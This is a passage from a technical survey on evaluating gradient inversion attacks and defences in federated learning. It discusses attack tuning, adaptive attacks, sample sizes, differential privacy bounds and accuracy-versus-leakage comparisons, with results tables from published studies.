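where $\tilde g$ is the noisy gradient. The prior's weight grows with the square of the noise scale, because a less reliable gradient should count for less. Raising the noise from 0.001 to 0.01 multiplies the right weight by 100. An attack tuned at the lower level will therefore trust the gradient far too much at the higher one and return a noisier picture than necessary, which exaggerates the benefit of adding noise.

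This is a reason to tune the attack separately for each defence and each strength. Huang and colleagues used one weight for every pruning rate from 50% to 99.9%, and one BatchNorm weight (0.001) for all defences. Their comparison is fairer than one with a single shared setting, but the attack may still have been weaker at some pruning rates than at others.

The evaluator should use the same number of settings and iterations when tuning for each defence, and tune on images that don't appear in the final results. If the best setting is at the edge of the range tested, the range was too narrow.

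### Restarts and the best run

Attacks start from random noise, so evaluators often run them several times and keep the best result. This is fair if they choose the result as an attacker would, for example by taking the run with the lowest objective value. It overstates the attack if they choose by comparing each result with the true image, which no attacker has.

*CENSOR* reports the best of four trials for each attack. Huang and colleagues chose the best of five ImageNet runs by LPIPS, which requires the original image. Valadi and colleagues used SSIM against the original image to choose both the attack's settings and its best run.

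If the PSNR of repeated runs follows a normal distribution, the best of four runs is on average about one standard deviation above the mean, and the best of 30 is about two above. If the standard deviation is 0.5 decibels against one defence and 2 decibels against another, keeping the best of four runs adds about 0.5 decibels to the first score and 2 to the second. The second defence would then look about 1.5 decibels worse even if the mean PSNR were the same for both.

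Choosing the best run by comparing each one with the true image makes more sense when the aim is to show that an attack fails. If the best of 30 runs is still noise, a real attacker, who has to choose without the true image, will do no better. Valadi and colleagues made this kind of argument. They also observed that when the attack on Swin-T worked, recognisable structure appeared within the first few iterations and stayed there in run after run, so a few restarts may be enough to detect serious leakage. To rank defences, the evaluator should report the run the attacker would have chosen, and can report the best run separately.

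### One attack is not enough

*Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* scores each defence by the strongest of four attacks. These are Inverting Gradients, the Cocktail Party Attack, Robbing the Fed and a new attack that first recovers the features entering the last layer. The results below are for batches of four CIFAR-10 images, from a test set of 50. The entries are the root of the mean squared error, so a lower value means more leakage:

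| Attack | Gaussian noise, 0.1 | Pruning, 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Inverting Gradients | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Cocktail Party | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Robbing the Fed | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| New attack | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Strongest of the four | 0.22 | 0.27 |

Noise looks like the better defence when Inverting Gradients is the only attack used, but pruning looks better when each defence is tested against the strongest attack on it. Inverting Gradients had failed against both defences. Both of its results are worse than the score of about 0.25, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, that a plain image in the average colour of CIFAR-10 would get.

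The row for the strongest attack is also flawed because it mixes threat models. Robbing the Fed needs a server that tampers with the model and, according to the paper, its new attack and Cocktail Party also need small malicious changes. Only Inverting Gradients fits an honest-but-curious server. The row's pruning score of 0.27 is worse than a plain image's, so all four attacks failed against pruning, but another attack might succeed.

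### How many images

Reconstruction quality varies a lot from image to image, so a small sample can easily produce the wrong ranking. In Huang and colleagues' attacks on single images, the average LPIPS was 0.19 without a defence and 0.22 with 70% pruning, and both had a standard deviation of 0.16 over 50 images. If the two sets of images were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

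$$\sqrt{\frac{0.16^2}{50}+\frac{0.16^2}{50}} = 0.032$$

and a 95% interval for the benefit of pruning would run from about −0.03 to 0.09. These averages alone can't show whether 70% pruning helps.

But Huang and colleagues attacked the same 50 images each time, so a paired test is possible. The evaluator subtracts the two scores for each image and calculates the interval from the 50 differences. Images that leak badly without a defence often leak badly with one, and subtracting removes this shared variation. If the correlation between the two sets of scores were 0.9, the standard error would fall to 0.010 and the interval would be about 0.01 to 0.05, a small but clear benefit. The paper gives only averages and standard deviations, so readers can't do this calculation. When the batch is larger than one, the evaluator should pair whole batches, because images in the same batch share a gradient.

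CENSOR's tests use ten images from each dataset. If the scores had the same spread and were not paired, a test with ten images could reliably detect only LPIPS differences of about 0.15 or more.

Small samples are even less informative about rare successes. If an attack fails on all $n$ randomly chosen images, the 95% upper limit on its true success rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If an attack fails on every image tested, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 26% for ten images, 6% for 50 and 3% for 100. A defence that stops the attack on ten out of ten images could still expose a quarter of a client's data. For a single target, as in Valadi and colleagues' tests, the limit would be 95%. A failure is stronger evidence, though, when the evaluator has picked an image that seems vulnerable, as they did.

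### When a defended client seems to leak more

Sometimes a results table shows more leakage with a defence than without it. If the defence only alters the gradient, the undefended client must be at least as exposed to the best attacker, because anyone who receives the original gradient can add the noise, prune the entries or keep only the signs, and then run the same attack. The extra leakage in the table is therefore either random variation or a sign that the attack on the undefended client was badly tuned.

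The same reasoning applies to two strengths of one defence. In *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses*, the Inverting Gradients attack had errors of 0.25, 0.23 and 0.19 on batches of two when the client clipped the gradient to lengths of 8, 4 and 2 respectively. An attacker who receives the gradient clipped to 8 can shorten it to 2, so the tighter clipping can't leak more, and the 0.06 difference in error must come from chance or tuning. That difference is slightly larger than the 0.05 gap between noise and pruning in the strongest-attack comparison, which makes that ranking doubtful.

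The argument doesn't cover defences that change the training data, because the attacker can't turn an ordinary gradient into the gradient of a mixed image. It also doesn't apply if the defended and undefended models were trained separately, since one may leak more than the other. An attacker with extra information about one defence can also produce such a result, as may have happened with MixUp in Huang and colleagues' batches of 16. These are reasons to investigate the row before using it in a ranking.

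### Bounds on the reconstruction error

Mathematical bounds could avoid the dependence on particular attacks. *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* derives two kinds of bound on an attack's error, because experiments alone can't separate the strength of a defence from the computational limits of the attack. An upper bound guarantees that a specific attack's error won't exceed a certain amount. A lower bound applies to every possible attack and gives an error that none can go below on the hardest batch of data.

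The results apply to two-layer networks with random Gaussian weights and a squared loss. In the table, $d$ is the number of values in an example, $m$ is the number of hidden neurons, $B$ is the batch size and $\sigma$ is the scale of the noise in the observed gradient. The bounds leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Defence | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | $B\sqrt{d/m}$ | $\sigma\sqrt{d/m}$ |
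| Added noise of scale $\sigma_0$ | $(B+\sigma_0)\sqrt{d/m}$ | $\sigma\sqrt{d/m}$ |
| Clipping gradient $G$ to length $C$ | $B\sqrt{d/m}$ | $\sigma\max\{1, \lVert G\rVert/C\}\sqrt{d/m}$ |
| Dropping a share $p$ of neurons | $B\sqrt{d/((1-p)m)}$ | $\sigma\sqrt{d/((1-p)m)}$ |
| Pruning | Unknown | $\sigma\sqrt{d/((1-\hat p)m)}$ |

The upper bounds can show that a defence is weak. Clipping alone leaves the upper bound unchanged, so in this setting it does not protect against an attack that already works. Dropping half the neurons raises the bound by only 41%, and a wider network cancels the increase.

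The lower bounds can show that some error is unavoidable, but they all depend on noise, even in the row without a defence. When $\sigma$ is zero, the lower bound is zero and rules out nothing. The upper and lower bounds depend on $d$ and $m$ in the same way, but for a batch of 8 and noise of 0.01, the upper bound is about 800 times the lower one, ignoring constants, so the true difficulty could be anywhere in between.

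The paper proves no upper bound for pruning, because removing the smallest entries breaks the proof's assumption of Gaussian weights. A missing proof is weak evidence of protection, though the paper treats it as a sign that pruning may be the better defence. Pruning's lower bound depends on $\hat p$, the share of the gradient's squared sensitivity to the data that the deleted entries carried. If that share is 75%, the lower bound doubles. If it is close to zero, the bound hardly changes, however many entries the client removed.

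A lower bound for the hardest batch also doesn't guarantee that an ordinary photograph is safe, because an attacker who knows what photographs look like may reconstruct it much more accurately than the bound suggests.

The paper compares its theory with the error in recovering features from a ResNet-18, and reports that this error rises with batch size in every setting. Without a defence, it rises only from 0.171 for one image to 0.175 for eight, while the upper bound grows eightfold. But with noise of 0.1, the error falls from 0.850 for two images to 0.714 for four, then rises to 0.953 for eight. These results are compatible with the bounds but too irregular to confirm how error grows with batch size.

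### An attack that can check its own output

Exact attacks can confirm leakage without comparing the result with the private data. SPEAR does this with a final check against the observed gradient, but it needs a batch smaller than the number of values in each example. Tables of personal records rarely meet this condition because they have few columns. In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose attacking such tables by having the server send manipulated parameters.

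Like Robbing the Fed, the attack uses neurons that respond to records beyond different thresholds. Subtracting the rescaled gradients of two neighbouring neurons leaves only the records in the slice between their thresholds, added together with unknown weights. The attacker can recover a record exactly if it is alone in its slice, but it is difficult to tell whether it is.

To find out, the server divides the slice further in the next round and changes the last layer, which changes the weights. Suppose a slice contains the records $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, with weights 2 and 3, so the server sees $(2,3)$. In the next round the weights are 4 and 5. If the new thresholds separate the records, the server sees $(4,0)$ and $(0,5)$, and can rebuild the old vector as $0.5\,(4,0) + 0.6\,(0,5) = (2,3)$. If the records are still together, the server sees $(4,5)$, and no multiple of it equals $(2,3)$. Diana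 and colleagues prove that this test gives the right answer with probability 1 if the records in the slice are linearly independent and the loss meets a mild condition.

The attack recovered all 2,048 records within 11 rounds in a test that used California census data and a fully connected network with 1,000 neurons in the first layer. It confirmed them all in round 12 and returned no false ones. An earlier attack of the same type needed 20 rounds, even with an ideal setting that a real attacker wouldn't know. After four rounds, the earlier attack had recovered nearly 1,000 real records and about 430 false ones, and the attacker couldn't tell which were real.

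A confirmed record is conclusive evidence of leakage and doesn't depend on choosing a reconstruction metric or picking the best run. But the test can't confirm that a defence works. Diana and colleagues used double precision and left a systematic evaluation of defences to future work. Even a little noise would usually stop the old vector from being an exact combination of the new ones, so the test would fail whether or not the records were still recoverable. A similar problem arose with SPEAR++, where the success threshold was 90 decibels for clean gradients but 25 for noisy ones, because many of the reconstructions were very good but not exact.

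## What happens when the attacker knows the defence?

Inverting Gradients searches for an image whose gradient points in the same direction as the gradient the client sent. If the client prunes its gradient, even the private image may not match exactly. Suppose the true gradient is $(6, 3, 2)$ and the client keeps only the largest entry, sending $(6, 0, 0)$. The private image's gradient then has a cosine similarity of only $6/7$, or 0.86, to the sent one. A wrong image can score higher, and if the attack returns it, the evaluator records a success for pruning. But the attacker can see which entries are zero and ignore them in the guess's gradient too, which makes the private image a perfect match again.

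An adaptive attack is one that the attacker has redesigned for a specific defence. Testing with a fixed attack shows only whether the defence stops that attack, but clients also need protection from attackers who have read the paper that proposed the defence.

### The precedent from adversarial examples

Researchers ran into this problem earlier with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one year of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven of them worked by spoiling the derivatives that attacks follow. Some included a step with no useful derivative, some drew random numbers, and some chained so many computations that the derivatives vanished or exploded. The classifiers were still easy to fool with better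 derivatives. Athalye and colleagues beat six of the seven defences completely and one partly, within the rules each paper had set for attackers.

Papers proposing later defences began to include adaptive attacks, but these were often too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) used existing techniques to defeat all thirteen defences it examined from leading conferences, although nearly all had been published with adaptive tests. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence, with no analysis of what the new one required. Others had used an objective that could be fully met without producing a successful attack. The objective in Inverting Gradients has the same fault when the attack is used against pruning.

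The successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced, but no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. If that also holds for gradient leakage, no benchmark with a fixed list of attacks can conclusively rank defences.

### Four defences before and after one change

Luo and colleagues retested several gradient leakage defences on MNIST digits. They ran the standard Inverting Gradients attack and then a version adapted to each defence. The client pruned 90% of the gradient, or used Soteria to prune 80% of the fully connected layers' gradients. Dual pruning deletes the largest entries as well as the smallest, here the top 5% and the bottom 75%. The scores are PSNR in decibels:

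| Defence | Change to the attack | Standard attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRECODE | Fit the client's random vector along with the image | 3.6 | 57.4 |
| Dual pruning | Delete the same entries from the guess's gradient | 9.7 | 35.6 |
| Soteria | Delete the same entries from the guess's gradient | 10.8 | 38.7 |
| Pruning | Delete the same entries from the guess's gradient | 12.9 | 36.1 |

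PRECODE goes from the best of the four defences to the worst. The order of the other three no longer matters much, because at a PSNR of 35 decibels the typical pixel error is under 2% of the full range. A defence that rounds each layer to a different precision and hides the range of values did no better. The PSNR of the reconstructed images rose from 4.3 to 45.7 decibels when the attack also fitted the hidden minimum and maximum.

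Luo and colleagues suggest that an attacker might trick clients into revealing the details of a defence. The attacker doesn't need to do this for pruning, since the zeros are visible in the gradient. PRECODE is part of the shared model, so the server already has it.

The MNIST comparison has no undefended baseline, but the CIFAR-10 tests have one. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive attacks reached 19.3 decibels against pruning, 21.1 against dual pruning and 24.1 against Soteria, compared with 23.9 with no defence. Pruning therefore still gave some protection on these harder images, while Soteria gave none.

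Soteria alters only one layer's gradient, which was already a known weakness. The attack in *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage* exploits this by ignoring that layer. An attacker who doesn't know which layer it is can try each in turn. Early in training, the attack recovered CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly, even though the ignored layer held about 80% of the network's weights.

PRECODE protected images less well than no defence in a test on ImageNet pictures with a LeNet model, where the adaptive attack reached 28.7 decibels against PRECODE and 17.2 against an undefended client. This can happen because PRECODE changes the model as well as the gradient, and its extra fully connected layers may give the attacker more to match.

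### Solving for the client's random draw

PRECODE had failed twice before. It sits near the end of the network, so its random sampling changes the error signals that flow back to the first layer but not that layer's input. If the first layer is fully connected and the batch contains only one input, an attacker can still recover that input exactly by dividing the layer's weight gradient by its bias gradient. *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage* used this to recover images at over 150 decibels.

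Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland, who invented PRECODE, returned to it in *Combining Variational Modeling with Partial Gradient Perturbation to Prevent Deep Gradient Leakage* (2022). They point out that removing the bias parameters prevents the division, but they also devised an attack that ignores the gradients of the random module and everything after it. On a fully connected network, the attack raised PSNR on CIFAR-10 from 5.5 to 49.5 decibels, though it took more than three times as many iterations as an attack on an undefended client.

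On ResNet-18, the same attack reached only 10.2 decibels, compared with 16.3 without a defence. Scheliga and colleagues took this as a sign that PRECODE often protects convolutional networks well enough. Luo and colleagues later attacked PRECODE on the same type of network and dataset and rebuilt the images almost exactly, with an SSIM of 0.9998. Their attack kept the random layers' gradients and solved for the random draw. It was also stronger on undefended clients, so the set-ups differ, but that difference is much too small to explain the gap.

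This matters for the inventors' proposed repair, which adds noise only to the gradients of the layers before the random module. On the fully connected network, PRECODE with noise of 0.01 in those layers limited the attack to 11.4 decibels, while the same noise on the whole gradient allowed 18.7. But they tested the combination only against the attack that ignores the random layers. An attacker who solves for the random draw could use the gradients of the random layers, which contain no added noise.

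Dropout looks like an even more attractive defence, because many clients already train with it. In a separate paper, *Dropout is NOT All You Need to Prevent Gradient Leakage*, the same three researchers (Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland, 2022) attacked a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10. With a dropout rate of 25%, the SSIM of Inverting Gradients reconstructions fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the model's accuracy rose from 64.5% to 70.8%.

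They then gave the attacker the client's dropout masks, meaning the lists of activations that the client had set to zero. SSIM went back up to 0.93, so the gradient had contained the image all along. A real attacker doesn't have the masks, so their Dropout Inversion Attack starts with random ones and adjusts them together with the image. It lets each mask value lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and in the later tests it also penalises masks that drop too many or too few activations. The scores below are SSIM on single images, for models with random starting weights:

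| Model and dataset | Dropout rate | Standard attack, no dropout | Standard attack, dropout | Dropout Inversion Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 10% | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.88 |

Larger batches make the attack harder because each example has its own dropout masks, which add unknowns. On the small vision transformer, SSIM fell below 0.6 once the dropout rate reached 50% and the batch size reached 4.

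Giving the attacker the secret is a useful test for any randomised defence. If the attack then succeeds, the client's privacy depends entirely on nobody working out the secret.

### The right objective for a known defence

The Bayesian framework derives the attacker's objective from the defence's probability distribution, and this matters more for defences less simple than Gaussian noise. The paper tests one that sets a random half of the gradient entries to zero and then adds Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma = 0.1$. The noise hides which entries are missing, so the attacker can't copy the deletions. But for an entry $\nabla_i$ of the guess's gradient, the probability of seeing $\tilde g_i$ is

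$$p(\tilde g_i \mid x) = \tfrac12\,\varphi_\sigma(\tilde g_i) + \tfrac12\,\varphi_\sigma(\tilde g_i - \nabla_i)$$

where $\varphi_\sigma$ is the density of the noise. Suppose the guess predicts 2 and the client sent 0.05. The Euclidean distance counts this as a huge error. Under the formula above, the entry was probably deleted, so it hardly counts against the guess.

On 100 CIFAR-10 images at the start of training, the tailored attack averaged 20.7 decibels. Attacks with the cosine and Euclidean distances reached 18.7 and 16.6, even though each was tuned separately over 480 combinations of settings. Against Gaussian noise without deletions, the tailored attack reached 21.9 and the Euclidean one 21.8, and the theory predicts this near-equality. An evaluator who used only the Euclidean distance would conclude that the deletions add about five decibels of protection, although they add only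 about one against the tailored attack.

### Training a network to undo the defence

Learning to Invert, the attack by Wu and colleagues, doesn't need a hand-made objective:

1. Collect images similar to the client's.
2. Compute each image's gradient on the current model and apply the defence to it.
3. Train a network to predict the image from the defended gradient.
4. Feed it the gradient that the client sent.

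Wu and colleagues used a three-layer network, trained it on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and tested it on 1,000 others. Training took about an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The table gives PSNR in decibels for single images on LeNet. GIAS is the 2021 attack that searches with an image generator. Both older attacks include Wu and colleagues' changes for signs and pruning.

| Defence | Inverting Gradients | GIAS | Learning to Invert |
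|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3 | 33.4 | 24.8 |
| Signs only | 10.0 | 13.6 | 19.0 |
| Pruning, 99% | 8.8 | 14.4 | 15.9 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 8.3 | 9.4 | 20.2 |

Noise is the best of the three defences against Inverting Gradients but the worst against Learning to Invert. Sending only signs is the worst against Inverting Gradients, and pruning is the best against Learning to Invert. An evaluator who picked the attack with the best undefended score would have picked GIAS, which fails badly against noise.

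The pruning row also shows a limit to what an attacker gains by knowing the defence. This LeNet has about 15,000 parameters, so pruning at 99% leaves roughly 150 gradient entries for recovering 3,072 pixel values. Much of the 15.9 decibels probably reflects what CIFAR-10 images generally look like, since even a plain image scores about 12.

On short English sentences, Learning to Invert reconstructed text more accurately than TAG, the older text attack. Measured by pairs of adjacent words, its reconstructions overlapped with the original text by 44% without a defence and 32% under Gaussian noise, compared with 7% and 3% for TAG.

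Wu and colleagues tested single sentences and batches of at most four images. The trained network also fits only one state of the shared model, so an attacker would probably need to train a new network as the model changes.

### A stronger attack that isn't tailored

Some defences fail against an attack that simply searches better. The attack in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2022) searches for a smaller version of each picture, which cuts the unknowns for a 128 × 128 colour image from 49,152 to 3,072. A separate network then enlarges and cleans the result. The clients trained for five passes on batches of 16 ImageNet pictures. The attack returned recognisable images when clients rounded the gradient to three bits, kept only its largest 5%, or used Soteria or PRECODE. For clients that send only signs, Yue and colleagues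 did adapt the objective, replacing the sign function with a smooth curve.

In the same set-up, Inverting Gradients recovered nothing even without a defence, so it would have made all of these defences look excellent.

The cleaning network was trained on ImageNet's training pictures, and the private pictures also came from ImageNet, so the network may have supplied some of the detail. It can't account for everything, because the results were unrecognisable when Yue and colleagues removed the shrinking step and kept the cleaning network.

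### Does the attacker know too much?

Luo and colleagues object that Learning to Invert assumes the attacker has data distributed like the client's. That distribution is part of what the client wants to hide, and an attacker who already had such data would have less reason to attack.

Wu and colleagues' results weaken this objection but don't remove it. Their attack did nearly as well with 5,000 images as with 50,000. When the attacker had no images from the client's classes, the basic attack failed, but it recovered when they added artificial images with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as the attacker's own pictures. Its mean squared error was then 0.029 against noise, compared with 0.124 for GIAS, and 0.036 against sign compression, compared with 0.091 for GIAS. GIAS was slightly ahead against pruning. But all the classes came from CIFAR-10, so the attacker's pictures still resembled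 the client's in size and style. The attack may do much worse against a hospital whose scans don't resemble any images the attacker can collect.

It is harder to argue that the attacker won't know which defence the client uses. Luo and colleagues note that an honest-but-curious server may have legitimate access to that information. The client can keep its random draws secret, but a defence that relies on a secret method stops working for every client once someone publishes the method.

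The inventors of a defence usually design the adaptive attack on it, and they have little reason to make that attack strong. PRECODE's inventors found a flaw in their own method, but their attack was still too weak on ResNet-18.

SVDefense, Luo and colleagues' own defence, may have a similar gap. They argue that it resists adaptive attacks because it changes every gradient entry irreversibly. But an attacker doesn't need to reverse a defence if they can apply it to the guess. If $W$ is a layer's gradient after the client has weighted its channels, keeping the $k$ largest components amounts to sending

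$$U_k \Sigma_k V_k^\top = U_k U_k^\top W$$

and the server receives $U_k$ and the channel weights. An attacker can therefore weight the guess's gradient in the same way and multiply it by $U_k U_k^\top$, after which the private image is a perfect match, just as it is when the attacker copies a pruning mask. This might still fail, because the missing components could be the ones that identify the image. Luo and colleagues' adaptive test of SVDefense used Learning to Invert instead. It reached 14.3 decibels on CIFAR-10, compared with 15.9 against Gaussian noise of scale 0.1. That is good evidence about Learning to Invert but little evidence about the projection.

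### Why averaging doesn't remove fresh noise

Athalye and colleagues beat randomised classifiers by averaging derivatives over many random draws. This suits their problem because an adversarial example must fool the classifier on a future draw. In gradient inversion, the client has already made its draw, and the attacker sees one result, $\tilde g = g + \eta$.

Suppose the attacker adds noise to the guess's gradient $a$ as well, and averages $n$ draws into $\eta'$. If the gradient has $m$ entries and the noise has scale $\sigma$, the expected squared distance is

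$$\mathbb{E}\,\|a + \eta' - \tilde g\|_2^2 = \|a - \tilde g\|_2^2 + \frac{m\sigma^2}{n}$$

The last term is the same for every image, so on average it doesn't change which guess is best. With a finite number of draws, it only makes the search noisier. Luo and colleagues reach the same conclusion by comparing variances.

Solving for the noise doesn't work either, although solving for the random values defeated PRECODE and dropout. PRECODE's random vector has 256 numbers in its original tests, while ResNet-18's gradient has about 11 million entries, more than enough to determine the vector. Independent noise adds one unknown for every gradient entry, so the attacker can make any image fit perfectly by choosing the right noise. If the attacker prefers small noise, the search goes back to minimising the Euclidean distance.

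Noise isn't safe against every adaptive attack. Luo and colleagues exempt noise defences from the adaptive attacks in their main comparison because averaging fails, but Learning to Invert did very well against noise on LeNet. An attacker can also tune the image prior for the noise level.

Averaging helps the attacker when the client sends the same gradient several times with fresh noise each time. Averaging sixteen copies would cut the noise to a quarter of its original scale. In real training the model changes between rounds, so the attacker can't average the updates directly, but they can look for one image that fits all of them.

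### What a guarantee can rule out

Athalye and colleagues point out that showing a defence can be beaten takes one successful attack, while its author has to show that no attack can succeed. No list of failed attacks does that. Differential privacy can put a limit on every attack, because it restricts how much the output can depend on any one example. Let $\mathcal M$ be the randomised procedure that produces everything the attacker sees, and let $d$ and $d'$ be any two datasets that differ in one example. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set of outputs $S$,

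$$\Pr[\mathcal M(d) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal M(d') \in S] + \delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that the attacker would have seen almost the same thing if the example had been different. Suppose the attacker knows every other example and has narrowed the private one down to $N$ equally likely candidates. Applying the definition to each candidate and averaging gives

$$\Pr[\text{correct guess}] \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{N} + \delta$$

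With 1,000 candidates, $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, the attacker picks the right one at most 0.27% of the time, compared with 0.1% by guessing at random. This limit holds for any attack, including those not yet invented, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows everything about the defence except its random draws.

The guarantee weakens quickly as $\varepsilon$ grows. At $\varepsilon = 7$, the limit for 1,000 candidates is above 100%, so it rules out nothing. Yue and colleagues tested a differentially private defence, FedCDP, at values from 1.0 to 108.0, and $e^{108}$ is more than $10^{46}$. Attack tests are still useful when $\varepsilon$ is large, because the client may not leak even though the guarantee no longer rules it out.

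A guarantee of this kind requires the client to clip each example's gradient as well as add noise, because otherwise a single unusual example could change the total by more than the noise can hide. The guarantee weakens with every update that uses the same data. By the simplest accounting, 100 updates at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ add up to $\varepsilon = 10$, although tighter calculations can give a smaller total.

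A guarantee for the finished model doesn't necessarily cover the individual updates that the server receives. Yue and colleagues could still make out some structure in images at their strongest noise setting, and they conclude that differential privacy may not protect details such as pixels. A small $\varepsilon$ for each update would have kept any attacker from learning much about any one picture, so either $\varepsilon$ for a single update was large or the cleaning network supplied the structure. A paper that reports $\varepsilon$ should therefore state whether it covers one update, all of a client's updates or only the final model, and whether it protects one example or all of a client's data.

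## Are the defences compared at the same cost?

Enough noise defeats any attack but also ruins the model, so a table with one setting per defence is weak evidence of which defence is better. If defence A leaks less than defence B but also loses more accuracy, a weaker setting of A might do better than B on both leakage and accuracy, or worse on both.

Each setting gives a pair of numbers, the model's accuracy and the leakage. Many settings give a curve, and the fair comparison is between curves. For a client that needs an accuracy of at least $a$, the relevant leakage of defence $d$ is

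$$\ell_d(a) = \min_{s:\ \mathrm{acc}_d(s)\,\ge\, a} \mathrm{leak}_d(s)$$

which is the lowest leakage at any strength $s$ that keeps the model accurate enough. If one defence's curve is lower everywhere, it is the better choice for every client. If two curves cross, the choice depends on the accuracy the client needs, and the paper should say where they cross. Averaging over the curve would hide this.

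Interpolating between measured points can also be misleading. A client that alternates between two settings from round to round doesn't get an intermediate level of protection, because the attacker can concentrate on the rounds that use the weaker setting.

### A rough curve from 2021

Huang and colleagues tested enough pruning rates to draw a rough curve. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 five times under each defence and averaged the accuracy. The leakage scores below are for batches of 32, with an attacker who knows the labels and the BatchNorm statistics. Higher LPIPS means better protection.

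| Defence | Test accuracy | Average LPIPS | LPIPS of best-recovered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.37% | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Pruning, 70% | 93.01% | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Pruning, 90% | 90.57% | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Pruning, 95% | 89.92% | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Pruning, 99% | 88.61% | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Pruning, 99.9% | 83.58% | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| MixUp, four images | 92.31% | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| MixUp, six images | 90.41% | 0.49 | 0.28 |
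| InstaHide, four images | 90.04% | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| InstaHide, six images | 88.20% | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MixUp, four images, with 90% pruning | 91.37% | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| InstaHide, four images, with 90% pruning | 86.10% | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The fairest comparison is between 95% pruning and InstaHide with four images, because their accuracy is almost the same. InstaHide protects much better. Mixing six images instead of four lowers InstaHide's accuracy by nearly two points and does not improve protection at this batch size.

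Whether MixUp or pruning does better depends on the number of images. With four images, MixUp does slightly better than pruning would at the same accuracy, judging by the pruning rates on either side. With six, MixUp does slightly worse than 90% pruning, but the gaps are too small to show exactly where the ranking changes.

Adding MixUp to 90% pruning raises accuracy by 0.8 points over pruning alone, perhaps because MixUp often helps models generalise. The combination loses two points of accuracy, whereas pruning alone would lose about nine to reach the same average LPIPS of 0.62. However, the best-recovered image scores only 0.37, which pruning alone could match with a loss of about three points. Most of the combination's advantage therefore disappears for the person whose image is most exposed.

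Huang and colleagues recommend InstaHide with 90% pruning as the best trade-off at this batch size. This combination has the highest LPIPS, but a client that needs 90% accuracy can't use it. Adding the pruning to InstaHide lowers accuracy by four points and raises the average LPIPS by 0.04.

### What InstaHide costs the attacker

Huang and colleagues' estimate of 934 hours for recovering one image protected by InstaHide assumes that the attacker has to recover all 5,000 of the client's images first. The general formula, in hours on one consumer graphics card, is

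$$\frac{NT}{b}\,t + \frac{n}{b}\,t + 10 + \frac{1}{6}\left(\frac{NT}{5000}\right)^2$$

where $N$ is the number of private images, $T$ the number of passes over them, $b$ the batch size and $t$ the time to invert one gradient. The first term covers inverting every gradient. The next two cover collecting $n$ mixed images and training a network on them to spot mixtures that share a private image. The last covers sorting the mixtures by the images they contain.

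Huang and colleagues assume 50 passes, batches of 128, 15 minutes to attack each gradient, and 10,000 mixtures to train the network. For 5,000 private images, the four terms are about 488, 20, 10 and 417 hours, and the unrounded terms add up to about 934 hours. For 500,000 images, the total is 4.2 million hours, 99% of it for sorting. By comparison, attacking a single undefended or pruned gradient takes 15 minutes.

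That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the attack recovers a batch of 128 images in the quarter of an hour and all 5,000 in the 934 hours. Recovering all 5,000 without a defence would take about 10 hours, so InstaHide makes the job roughly 96 times longer, not 3,700 times. The formula's estimate falls to 292 hours with 20 passes, the number Huang and colleagues used in their own leakage tests.

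Other assumptions may make the attack look too easy. The estimate assumes that inverting batches of 128 produces usable mixtures, although the largest batch attacked in the experiments had 32 images. Either way, the estimate covers only one known attack, and a faster sorting algorithm would remove most of the protection for large datasets.

### When the defended model beats the undefended one

Luo and colleagues varied the strength of their own defence, SVDefense, but ran each rival at a single setting. These are some of their results for single CIFAR-10 images. The pFGD defence removes low-frequency components of the gradient.

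| Defence | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9 | 0.841 | 0.189 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.03 | 12.8 | 0.248 | 0.583 |
| Outpost | 18.0 | 0.378 | 0.635 |
| pFGD | 12.9 | 0.212 | 0.582 |
| Pruning, 90% | 19.3 | 0.692 | 0.322 |
| SVDefense | 12.5 | 0.138 | 0.587 |

SVDefense ranks first on every measure except LPIPS, where Outpost leads. But Gaussian noise nearly matches SVDefense on PSNR and LPIPS, so the main reason to prefer SVDefense over noise is its higher accuracy.

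In spoken keyword recognition, the undefended model reached 78.0% accuracy, SVDefense 79.9% and Gaussian noise 53.5%. Noise also protected less well than SVDefense. Weaker noise would presumably bring accuracy back towards 78.0% but leak more, so it should not beat SVDefense on either accuracy or protection.

This argument depends on SVDefense beating the undefended model, which a defence that discards information shouldn't normally do. SVDefense also changes how the server combines updates, giving more weight to clients whose classes are more balanced. Luo and colleagues say this change is meant to improve accuracy and doesn't affect protection. An undefended system could use it too, so the fair baseline is an undefended model with the same weighting.

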